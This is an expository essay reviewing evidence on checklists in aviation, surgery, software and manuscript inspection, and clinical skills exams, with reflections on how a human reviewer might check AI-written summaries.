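Paper checklists don't mark the reader's place, which matters more the longer the list is. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that people omit about 1 item in 100 from a list they can't tick off, and 3 in 1,000 from one they can. One airline's Boeing 757 crews had 50 items to check between starting the engines and takeoff, and another's had 13. If crews omitted 1 item in 100 and omissions were independent, they would miss at least one item 39% of the time with the longer list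 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 12% of the time with the shorter one. But a crew that misses one item on the longer list still checks the other 49. According to Degani and Wiener, the greater danger is that pilots who find a list tedious will rush it or stop using it.

### The checklist nobody started

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that provide enough lift for takeoff at low speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, whose first item was the flaps. An automatic warning should also have sounded, but it had no electrical power, and the investigators could not establish why.

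The pilots knew they needed flaps but never moved the flap lever. While taxiing, the first officer had looked up the maximum takeoff weight for a flap setting of 11 degrees. *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, an account of the crash by the US Federal Aviation Administration, adds that the crew had entered the right flap setting into the takeoff computer.

The NTSB could not be sure why, but its explanation was that the first officer was busy when he would normally have extended the flaps, soon after the aircraft left the parking area. The airport had just changed runways, so he had to listen to a new information broadcast and check the aircraft's weight against the limit for a shorter runway. The captain also missed a turn. By the time they had dealt with all this, the aircraft was well past the place where the flaps were usually extended, and both men may have assumed that this had been done.

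The same distractions could also explain why nobody started the checklist. Other checklists have a cue, such as the cabin door closing or the plane reaching the line before the runway, but a crew could run the taxi checklist at any point on the way to the runway. The captain was supposed to call for it, and the first officer was supposed to ask if he didn't, but neither did. In the terms used earlier, this was a skipped error, and the checklist could not prevent it because the pilots skipped the checklist too.

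Accidents like Flight 255's have happened several times. In their presentation *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it. Accident records don't show how often checklists work, though, because they leave out flights on which the crew caught the error and landed safely.

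### How experienced crews use their checklists

In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) studied deviations from written procedures on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation he could observe, 899 in all. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot, 314 were in flying and operating the aircraft, and 194 were in the use of checklists. The checklist deviations fell into six groups.

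| What the pilots did | Times |
|---|---|
| Used the list to set the controls instead of setting them first and then checking | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Omitted an item, or did or answered it incompletely | 42 |
| Ran the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 |
| Failed to call for the list | 13 |

Crews deviated from checklists an average of 3.2 times per flight, which is a small number compared with the 197 challenges and responses on one airline's ten checklists. Many deviations were trivial, such as replying "set" instead of reading out a number. In the 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman analysed for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Still, 44 deviations on those flights put the aircraft into a state the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or a badly configured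 system.

The 43 faulty answers in the second row may have had two different causes. Some pilots probably answered from memory, because they had set the switch themselves a minute before. That memory is unreliable, because a pilot who has set the same switch on hundreds of flights may be remembering an earlier one. Other pilots may have looked at the switch and seen what they expected to see. One captain answered "On" when the air supply from the auxiliary power unit was off. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". A pilot who does this makes an error without noticing it, whereas one who answers from memory skips the check.

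Berman judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, so he would have missed any pilot who faced the right panel but took nothing in. He was also the only observer, so nobody could test whether a second person would have recorded the same deviations.

Pilots' accounts suggest that it is common to look at a wrongly set control and see it as correct. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had done this at some time and answered the checklist accordingly. Several described checklists turning into a "sing-song". In the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, which also took off without flaps, the crew did run the checklist. The cockpit recording contains the challenge "flaps" and a correct-sounding reply less than a second later, which left little time to look.

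A wrong setting can survive several checks in this way. If the same expectation leads people to miss the error each time, repeated checks offer much less protection than they seem to. Before a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in 2005, someone left the cabin pressure control on manual, probably during maintenance. Dismukes and Berman recount that the pilots missed it in their preparations, on the checklist before starting the engines, and on the one after takeoff. The pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

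Experience does not remove the problem. Pilots in their first year in a given seat and aircraft type made about as many deviations as those who had been in theirs longer, though all three airlines hired only people with substantial flying experience. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes studied 75 reports in which pilots described their own memory failures, and similarly attributed the failures to the way normal memory works in well-practised routines rather than to a lack of expertise. Practice may even make the problem worse, because a pilot who knows the list by heart can recite it while thinking about something else.

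The second pilot is supposed to catch such lapses, but crews corrected only 28 of the 194 checklist deviations. They did much better with conspicuous lapses, such as when one pilot forgot to call for a checklist and the other suggested it in ten of the 13 cases. Rank seems to have mattered too. Captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, and first officers corrected 12.1% of those that captains made. The first officers may have noticed fewer deviations, or noticed them and kept quiet.

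The most practical remedy in Degani and Wiener's report is to have pilots answer checklist items with the actual value, such as "125", instead of "checked" or "set". Pilots can say those words without reading anything, and one crew did so while their speed markers were still in position for landing. To give a value, a pilot has to get it from somewhere, preferably the instrument. This makes an automatic answer harder but not impossible, since the Delta first officer's automatic reply included the flap setting.

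### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist deals with the problem of timing by tying each of its three pauses to an event that nobody can overlook. At "sign in", before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site, and check for allergies and breathing risks. At "time out", just before the first incision, all team members give their names and roles, confirm the patient and procedure again, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and discuss what could go wrong. At "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that all instruments and sponges have been counted and that specimens are labelled correctly.

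In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared patients who had surgery before each hospital introduced the checklist with those who had surgery afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. WHO describes the improvements as "dramatic" on its *Patient safety* page, and hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

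Ontario told all its hospitals to use a surgical safety checklist, which let researchers study the results under ordinary conditions. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months afterwards. Most of the hospitals used a Canadian version of the WHO list. Deaths and complications barely changed.

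| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Odds ratio for death | 0.54 (0.35 to 0.83) | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Odds ratio for complications | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the outcome became less likely, and for rare outcomes it is close to the ratio of the two risks. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The intervals for Haynes and colleagues come from a simple calculation on their published percentages that treats every patient as independent, so the true intervals are probably wider. The Ontario figures, which are adjusted for differences between patients, are compatible with anything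 from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist may have saved some lives there, but it did not halve deaths.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ontario's patients were about half as likely to die as those in the eight hospitals even before the checklist, but this lower risk can't by itself explain the difference in results. If deaths had fallen in the same proportion as in the first study, Ontario's rate would have dropped from 0.71% to about 0.38%, or some 350 fewer deaths in three months, and a study of that size would easily have detected the drop. Low risk explains the result only if a smaller share of Ontario's deaths came from missed steps that a checklist can restore, perhaps because staff were already carrying out those steps.

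The results within the first study fit this idea. At the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance, while at the other four they fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%, and wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. A checklist ought to work this way, because staff who are reminded of a known step miss it less often and fewer patients suffer as a result, so a hospital that already gives antibiotics on time has less to gain.

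Ontario's staff may also have used the checklist badly. Hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but they based those reports on ticked forms. *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy, Senter and colleagues, 2012) compared such records with what observers saw in 142 operations on children at one hospital. The records showed that staff had completed the part before the incision every time, but observers never saw them complete it, and on average staff carried out four of its 13 items. If Ontario's operating theatres were similar, the Ontario study measured the effect of requiring a checklist more than that of using one. The eight hospitals in the first study had trained their staff, who knew that researchers were watching.

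Better teamwork may also have contributed to the gains in the first study. Haynes and colleagues designed the checklist partly to improve communication, and a nurse who has introduced herself to the surgeon may find it easier to speak up later. The first officers who corrected so few of their captains' deviations might have benefited from similar encouragement. If teamwork accounts for much of the benefit, that part would not carry over to one person checking a document alone.

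The first study's design was weak because it had no comparison hospitals that carried on without the checklist. Any other improvement over the same months would have looked like an effect of the checklist. Urbach and colleagues also compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, and the low complication rate suggests their hospital records may have missed many complications, but these weaknesses don't make the first study's result more reliable.

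The best later test is *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), in which Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time, in random order. They compared specialties that had started using it with those still waiting, which helps to separate the checklist's effect from general improvement over time. Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations to 11.5% of 2,263, a drop of 8.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 10.5). Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

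This is good evidence that a checklist can reduce complications even in a rich country, and it counts against the view that the first study's results came entirely from its design. But the study randomised only five specialties, and staff knew when they were using the list. Considering the Ontario results as well, the checklist probably helps where staff carry it out and had been omitting important steps, and an order to adopt it probably doesn't guarantee either condition. None of these studies counted the errors that staff caught, so they give no detection rate to compare with those from the radiotherapy checklist.

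### From omitted actions to unknown faults

Pilots and surgeons know before they start what has to happen and where to look. For example, a checklist can give the correct flap lever position for each takeoff. Someone reviewing an AI-written summary usually doesn't know whether it contains an error, or what and where the error would be. Richard L. Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, praised the checklist because it can never forget an item "that has been included in it", but a list written in advance will often not include a particular false date or invented symptom.

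The evidence applies better to the reviewer's own actions. A competent reviewer knows to open the cited source and compare every dose with a reference, but may forget when interrupted, much as the crew of Flight 255 forgot the flaps. A short checklist could guard against that, especially if she has to complete it at a point she can't skip by accident, such as before the summary goes into a patient's record. She would find it harder to answer from habit if she had to write down the dose she found in the source instead of ticking "dose checked". However, nobody in these studies tested such a list on text.

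The most common checklist deviation on Berman's flights was going straight to the checklist without first doing the tasks that were supposed to come before it. At one airline, the pilot preparing for descent was supposed to work through a sequence of tasks that included scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings, and then run a shorter checklist that left out the scan. Pilots who went straight to the checklist could complete every item without making the scan. A reviewer who goes straight to her list could likewise answer every question without reading the summary through, and so lose her best chance of noticing a fault that the list's author did not foresee.

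## General and specific checklists for inspecting software documents and manuscripts

Reviewing an AI summary is more like searching a finished document for faults, as software engineers and journal reviewers do, than like running a cockpit checklist. Experiments in both fields have tested lists that differ in how precisely they specify what to look for and how.

### A question or a procedure

Before programmers write a large program, someone usually writes a requirements document describing what it must do, and colleagues inspect that document for faults. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three inspection methods, using 48 graduate students in teams of three.

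All the students received a written classification of faults, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Some teams had only this and read freely. Others also had a general checklist of questions taken from several industrial ones. In the remaining teams, each student followed a "scenario", a set of steps for finding one class of fault. One student looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

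One general question was "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" A reviewer using a scenario took each output of the system, checked the values written to it, and named at least one function that used it. A reviewer can answer the general question after skimming the document, but she has to find a function to name it. For an AI-written medical summary, a general item might be "Are all doses correct?", while a scenario might have the reviewer find each dose in the summary and write the dose from the patient's record beside it.

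The students inspected two documents, one for a system that monitors water levels (24 pages, 42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). Some of the faults were in the original documents, and the researchers introduced the others by accident when they adapted the documents, so there may have been more that nobody knew about. Each student had two hours to search alone before the team met to combine its findings.

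In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The table shows the average share of known faults that teams reported in each experiment.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
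|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reading | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| General checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Across both documents, students found 51% of the faults with scenarios and 35% with the other two methods combined. Professionals found 38% and 21%, respectively. The students' team scores imply that scenarios improved detection by about 40% over free reading and 58% over the general checklist, more than the improvement of about 35% sometimes reported.

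The general checklist did no better than free reading. Among the students, the two methods did not differ significantly. Among the professionals, free reading was significantly better, and all four checklist inspections found less than 20% of the faults. Four inspections are too few to conclude that checklists make inspections worse. The free readers already had the classification of faults, so they knew what kinds of fault to look for, and the checklist's extra questions did not help students or professionals find more.

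The scenarios' success is more impressive because Porter and Votta scored reviewers on every known fault, and the scenarios addressed less than half of them. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) report in *Are the perspectives really different?* that students using scenarios in the original experiment found more of the faults their scenarios targeted than students using the other methods did, and about as many of the others. Porter and Votta don't give false-alarm rates, however, so the scenarios may also have led reviewers to object more often to sound requirements.

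The team meetings added nothing on average. In the professionals' meetings, reviewers found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but lost 6.7% that someone had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked reviewers out of some faults and that reviewers forgot others or could not reconstruct them. A team should probably collect its members' written lists before any discussion, so that it keeps the faults they found.

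### Mixed results elsewhere

Other researchers repeated the experiment with the same two documents. Regnell and colleagues summarise the results.

| Place | Setting | Reviewers | Did scenarios find significantly more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland (original) | University | 48 | Yes |
| Lucent Technologies | Company | 18 | Yes |
| Bari | University | 30 | No |
| Strathclyde | University | 50 | Only in the cruise control document |
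| Linköping | University | 24 | No |

Both clear successes came from the researchers who developed the scenarios. Lanubile and Visaggio (*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, 1997) used the original team's materials in Bari and still found no advantage, though they had difficulty adapting the materials to people with a different culture and different skills.

A later meta-analysis by Hayes confirmed that the results differed too much to treat as one effect. Hayes suggested two possible reasons: the American reviewers knew the documents' formal notation better, and cruise control was more common in American cars than European ones. Hayes could not test either explanation with the data. But the Strathclyde result counts against the second, because reviewers in Scotland benefited from scenarios only on the cruise control document.

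The results for general checklists are more consistent. Inspectors using one did not find significantly more faults than those using free reading in any of the three experiments that compared the two methods (Maryland, Lucent and Bari). Some later work on program code is more favourable. *On the effects of program slicing for vulnerability detection during code inspection* cites an experiment by Rong and colleagues, who concluded that checklists helped students inspect code.

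### Is it the focus or the instructions?

A scenario gives a reviewer a narrower task than a general checklist does and also tells her how to carry it out. Either difference could explain why scenarios did better in Maryland and at Lucent. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, separated the two by comparing scenarios with checklists that had an equally narrow focus but no instructions on how to check. There was no clear difference between the two methods in how many faults the 43 graduate students found or how efficiently they worked, and the students preferred the focused checklists.

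This suggests that much of any benefit comes from the narrow focus. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the experiment took place in Bari, where the original scenarios had shown no advantage either. Results from an earlier preliminary study in Kaiserslautern tended to favour instructions.

Giving reviewers different narrow tasks does not always lead them to find different faults. In perspective-based reading, a related method, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document, such as a software tester, and builds a model from it. Regnell and colleagues assigned 30 students to the roles of user, designer or tester, ten to each, and found no significant difference between the groups in how many faults they found or in which ones. Asking reviewers to read an AI answer "as a doctor" and "as a patient" may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

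Perspective-based reading beat free reading in several other experiments that Regnell and colleagues describe, but not for all reviewers or documents. In one with 66 people, it raised the detection rates of reviewers with little or moderate experience, but the improvement for highly experienced reviewers was not significant. The method also made people less productive. In an experiment at NASA, it helped individual professionals find more faults in general documents but not in documents from their own line of work, perhaps because they already had a good way of reading those.

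Detailed instructions can also hinder reviewers. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, describes an experiment in which Wurzel Gonçalves had 70 people review program code with a plain checklist, a guided one that told them what to check, where and when, or no aid. It was designed to test whether checklists help by reducing the load on working memory. The guided checklist helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code, but the plain one worked better for complex code. Wurzel Gonçalves explains that the guided list restricts how reviewers approach a complex task, while the plain one lets them choose how to work through the code. Horizons gives no detection rates, so the size of the effects is unclear.

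*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a research survey, also reports that checklists help with complex reviews but may lower performance on simpler ones. The disagreement about simple code may come from differences in the lists or in the reviewers' experience. The survey also reports that a reviewer's working memory affects how well she detects "delocalized" defects, which are spread over several places in the code. Like the misleading order of events in Ms Reed's summary, these defects can only be seen by considering the separate parts together. A checklist that keeps the reviewer's attention on one line at a time could make that harder.

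### Checking reports of medical trials

Experts who review manuscripts for medical journals have to judge many things at once. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested whether beginners with a specific list could take over one part of this work, checking whether reports of randomised trials contain the information they should.

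The online tool COBPeer covers nine items. Eight come from CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, and include how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, what harms occurred and where they registered the trial. Bullet points under each of these eight items specify what the report should contain. The ninth item asks whether the researchers switched their primary outcome, the main result they had promised to measure. To answer it, the reviewer compares the manuscript with the trial's entry in a public register.

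The study used the submitted versions of 119 manuscripts that 24 journals later published. A different early-career researcher assessed each one with COBPeer after completing a training module. None of these researchers had reviewed a trial report before. Each manuscript had also had an average of 2.5 journal reviewers, and Chauvin and colleagues compared the researchers' verdicts with those reviewers' comments. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials, supplied the correct answers.

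The table gives sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity (the share of adequately reported items that reviewers did not flag). A specificity of 63% means a false-alarm rate of 37%.

| Item | Sensitivity, COBPeer | Sensitivity, usual review | Specificity, COBPeer | Specificity, usual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine items | 84% | 19% | 63% | 80% |
| The eight CONSORT items | 86% | 20% | 61% | 77% |
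| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 95% | 88% |
| Participant flow | 92% | 18% | 21% | 79% |
| Harms | 97% | 10% | 8% | 75% |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 11% | 77% | 98% |

The manuscripts had 421 inadequately reported items and 650 adequate ones. The beginners using COBPeer found 352 of the inadequate items and raised 241 false alarms, while the usual reviewers found 80 and raised 131. The average manuscript had 3.5 inadequate items. A beginner found about three of them and raised two false alarms, so an editor would have to discard two of every five objections.

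The beginners were better at telling inadequate items from adequate ones, not just more suspicious. The usual reviewers objected to 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so their objections didn't indicate which items the experts would fault. The d′ score, which allows for how suspicious reviewers are, is about 0 for the usual reviewers and about 1.3 for the beginners.

For harms, however, the beginners' high detection rate means very little, because they flagged this item in 113 of the 119 manuscripts, including 44 of the 48 that had reported harms adequately. Flagging every manuscript without reading any would have given slightly better sensitivity and only slightly worse specificity. For trial registration, by contrast, they found 16 of 18 faults with only five false alarms, probably because a registration number is easy to look for.

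The training results are consistent with this. Everyone assessed trial registration correctly in the practice extracts, but only 41% of assessments were correct for harms and 32% for participant flow. Beginners had bullet points listing what to look for in each case, but deciding whether an account of harms is complete takes more judgement than finding a registration number.

The rule for combining the verdicts probably added to the false alarms. COBPeer marked an item as inadequate if even one bullet point was missing, but the experts did so only if the gap was a real barrier to a systematic review. Many of the false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the experts considered too small to matter. The experts later rechecked all 372 false alarms from both groups and changed their minds about only eight.

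Detecting switched outcomes is perhaps the closest match to checking an AI answer against its source. A manuscript can describe its new primary outcome clearly, so reviewers can find the switch only by comparing the manuscript with the register. The beginners, whom COBPeer prompted to make this comparison, caught 22 of the 36 switches, while the usual reviewers caught four. The beginners also wrongly reported 19 switches among the other 83 manuscripts, compared with two for the usual reviewers.

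### What the scores count

The COBPeer study does not show how much of the improvement came from the list. The beginners had training, knew they were in a research project and had only this task, while the usual reviewers had a whole manuscript to judge and were not specifically told to check these items. Some reviewers may have noticed a gap and thought it too minor to mention. A fairer test of the list would give another group of beginners the same training and single task without COBPeer.

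COBPeer's bullet points gave the correct standard, which made its items much more specific than the questions on the software reviewers' general checklist. Only the item on switched outcomes also gave a procedure, as the scenarios did. The general checklist's questions often gave neither a standard nor a procedure, which may explain why they helped so little.

The detection rates of 84% for COBPeer and 51% for students using scenarios are not comparable, because the studies counted different faults. The students' score included faults that no scenario covered. Chauvin and colleagues scored reviewers only on COBPeer's nine items, so a usual peer reviewer who noticed a faulty statistical analysis or an unjustified conclusion got no credit.

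Suppose each manuscript had as many unlisted faults as listed ones, and the beginners reported none of the unlisted ones. Their overall detection rate would fall from 84% to 42%. The usual reviewers would match that rate if they found 65% of the unlisted faults. Nobody knows whether they did, because the study did not count those faults.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest a two-step review in which beginners first check the reporting with COBPeer and experts then concentrate on what requires subject knowledge. They warn that this could lengthen the process and create more work for the manuscripts' authors, and they call for a randomised trial to test it.

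## Expert overall ratings against checklists in clinical skills examinations

Chauvin and colleagues found that beginners with a specific list caught far more reporting gaps than experienced reviewers without one. Many researchers in medical education, by contrast, argue that an expert who watches a trainee at work and gives an overall rating judges better than one who ticks off items on a checklist.

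Much of the evidence comes from the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, which Harden and Gleeson described in 1979. Candidates move through a series of stations, with a few minutes at each for a set task, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient or operating on a model. An examiner watches and ticks actions on a checklist, gives an overall rating, or does both. A panel of experts usually writes the checklist. According to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (2025), checklists often don't show whether a candidate did badly for lack of knowledge, skill or reasoning. Overall ratings can take more into account but are more open to the examiner's biases.

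### Surgeons rating trainee surgeons

Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) tested both methods on 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training. Each resident performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations, and two surgeons marked them at each station. One filled in a checklist for that operation and then gave overall ratings, while the other gave only overall ratings.

The researchers first measured how consistently residents who did well at one station did well at the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The result was 0.79 for the checklists and 0.85 for the surgeons who gave only overall ratings. Adding stations makes an examination more reliable, and the standard Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many the checklists would need to catch up:

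8 × (0.85 × 0.21) / (0.79 × 0.15) ≈ 12

So an examination marked by checklist would need about 12 stations to match eight marked by overall rating.

The overall ratings also tracked the residents' level of training more closely than the checklist scores did. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in training level, and adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%. Level of training is an imperfect measure of skill, since some people train for years without becoming good. But Regehr and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used independent evaluations of the finished operations instead, which is stronger evidence for the overall ratings.

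### How an expert can lose to a novice

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family doctors. Each interviewed two simulated patients for 15 minutes, and an examiner scored the interview with a yes-or-no checklist and an overall rating. The practising doctors received significantly higher overall ratings than the students and residents, but significantly lower checklist scores.

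The usual explanation is that novices work through a routine, while experts recognise a pattern and ask only what they need to confirm it. An invented station shows how this could affect the marks. The patient has a severe headache that came on within seconds, which can mean bleeding around the brain. Three of the 20 checklist items are critical: asking how quickly the pain began, checking for a stiff neck and arranging an urgent scan. A trainee covers every item except those three, including diet, sleep and family history, then diagnoses migraine. An experienced doctor asks about the onset first, completes the other two critical items and skips most of the rest.

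| | Trainee | Experienced doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Routine items completed | 17 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Critical items completed | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Score with all items equal | 17/20 = 85% | 11/20 = 55% |
| Score with critical items worth 5 points | 17/32 = 53% | 23/32 = 72% |

If every checklist item counts equally, the trainee who would have sent the patient home easily outscores the experienced doctor. An examiner giving an overall rating would presumably put the doctor far ahead.

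The last row gives part of the reply, which is that the example counts more against equal weights than against checklists. But better weights are hard to choose. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors who devise checklists often disagree about both the items and their weights.

There is also a case for making everyone complete the routine items. An examiner can't always tell whether a candidate skipped a question because it was unnecessary or because she forgot it. In Hodges and colleagues' experiment, the practising doctors' final diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those of the students and residents. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could detect only a large difference, but it doesn't show that the doctors made better decisions by covering fewer of the listed items.

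Later results suggest that the 1999 paper's title was too sweeping. Examiners used both checklists and overall ratings to score internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years at a total of 27 stations. At 13 stations, scores rose with training equally under both methods. At only one did the ratings rise while the checklist scores did not. All these residents were still in training, so the results don't show how practising doctors would score.

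### What the larger comparison found

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) combined 45 studies with 1,819 trainees. Trainees with high checklist scores generally had high overall ratings too (average correlation 0.76). Both methods usually separated more experienced trainees from less experienced ones about equally well, but when they differed, the overall rating typically did better.

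The review has two limitations. First, its "global rating scales" had six items on average, such as handling of instruments or flow of the procedure, while its checklists had 19. Many of the studies therefore compared a few broad judgements with many narrow ones, rather than a single overall judgement with a checklist. Second, the review covered mainly technical tasks on models and simulators. Sherbino points out in *A Checklist Manifesto* that it excluded studies with simulated patients, the setting in which Hodges and colleagues had seen experienced doctors lose marks.

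*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) found a clearer advantage for a checklist. Fifteen interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants each made an ultrasound recording of the same healthy man's heart. An expert who did not know who had made each recording gave each of the 45 an overall rating from 1 to 5. He then went back and graded several features of every image from 0 to 5, for up to 440 points per recording.

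Both methods distinguished interns, residents and consultants. The median overall rating was 1 for interns and 4 for both residents and consultants, although consultants' ratings were significantly higher than residents'. The median checklist total was 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. A second expert scored ten of the recordings, and the two experts agreed much more closely on checklist totals than on overall ratings.

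The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The figures are reliability coefficients, with a maximum of 1.

| Study | What had to match | Checklist | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regehr and colleagues | The same candidates' scores at different stations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ilgen and colleagues | The same candidates' scores at different stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Ilgen and colleagues | Different examiners' scores | 0.81 | 0.78 |
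| Nielsen and colleagues | Two experts' scores | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The gap in the last row is due more to the scales than to the experts. When Nielsen and colleagues averaged the checklist grades to put them on roughly the same scale as the overall rating, agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.66, barely above the 0.61 for the overall rating. Summing many small judgements had made the checklist totals look more precise, as it did with clause-by-clause scores for summaries.

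This checklist also included graded judgements of quality, so an expert had to complete it. Even so, it may have penalised at least one efficient expert. The lowest consultant total was 109, just below the median for interns, yet no consultant received an overall rating below 3. That consultant may have lost points by leaving out many of the recommended images, since each missing image scored zero.

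Raters using checklists don't always agree. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training* (2014), eight raters reassessed videos of 22 residents treating simulated emergencies. Their agreement on the checklists was 0.30 for whether actions were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely. Among all 144 residents in the study, checklist scores correlated at 0.19 with overall ratings. Even with a checklist, judging whether someone acted soon enough in an emergency is probably harder than grading a recorded image.

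### High scores despite dangerous errors

The strongest argument for overall ratings is that candidates can pass a checklist after doing something dangerous. In *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists*, Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011) filmed 34 first-year residents inserting a central line (a tube into a large vein) on a simulator. Two trained evaluators scored each video with a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a rating scale that ended with a judgement of overall competence.

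The evaluators judged 13 residents not competent, but 11 of them had scored at least 80% on both checklists. Of those 11, five had seriously breached sterility, which can cause infection. Four had let go of the guidewire, typically for about half a minute, and a loose guidewire can slip into the patient's bloodstream. The other two had made more than six attempts to reach the vein. The published table implies that three of the 13 failed each checklist, so at most ten could have passed both. With either figure, most of the residents judged not competent passed both checklists.

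The 21-item checklist included "Never let go of the guidewire". An examiner who saw a resident let go could record it, but a resident who did everything else correctly would still score 20 out of 21, or 95%. The 10-item checklist had no specific item for keeping hold of the wire or staying sterile throughout, and neither list counted attempts, so examiners had nowhere on the form to record some errors.

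With the pass mark raised to 90%, six of the 13 incompetent residents would still have passed each checklist, and four or five of the 21 competent ones would have failed.

The comparison favoured overall ratings because Ma and colleagues used them as the standard for competence. The evaluators also agreed only moderately about who was competent (kappa 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Still, the written reasons for failing residents describe real hazards, so the low ratings reflected more than personal preference.

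Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures*, found the same weakness using 218 videos of 47 residents. Serious errors were the most common reason for judging a performance not competent, yet many such performances met checklist pass marks set by traditional methods. This time the raters agreed almost perfectly about competence, with kappas from 0.84 to 1.00.

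Neither study planted errors or had a separate panel count them. If both raters missed a breach of sterility, it would not have lowered the overall rating or appeared in the results. Overall ratings caught some dangerous errors that checklist totals hid, but we don't know what share of all dangerous errors they caught.

Most research on these examinations can't supply that figure because the examinations are meant to measure a lasting ability. By that standard, a good score stays similar from station to station and rises with training. A skilled surgeon who drops a guidewire once is still skilled, so a score designed to measure skill should hardly change. But that one lapse may matter more to the patient than everything the surgeon did well. A method that ranks surgeons very well can therefore still be poor at finding the operation that went wrong.

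### Counting the errors themselves

Canadian researchers tried to solve the problem by writing a checklist of errors instead of steps. They watched 16 videos of residents performing lumbar punctures on simulators, listed the serious and common mistakes, and cut the list to 15 items with help from 13 experts. They then scored 18 videos with both this list and a conventional 21-item checklist. Overall judgements of competence again served as the standard.

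The error list had an AUC of 0.85 for identifying incompetence, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The conventional list had an AUC of 0.11, and the researchers concluded that it was much less accurate. But 0.11 is far worse than chance. It would mean that incompetent residents outscored competent ones in 89% of comparisons, which would be strange, since competent residents had the higher average on both of Ma and colleagues' checklists. The calculation may instead have treated a high score as a sign of incompetence, which makes sense for a list of errors but not for a list of correct steps. If so, the conventional list's true AUC was 0.89, at least as good as the error list's.

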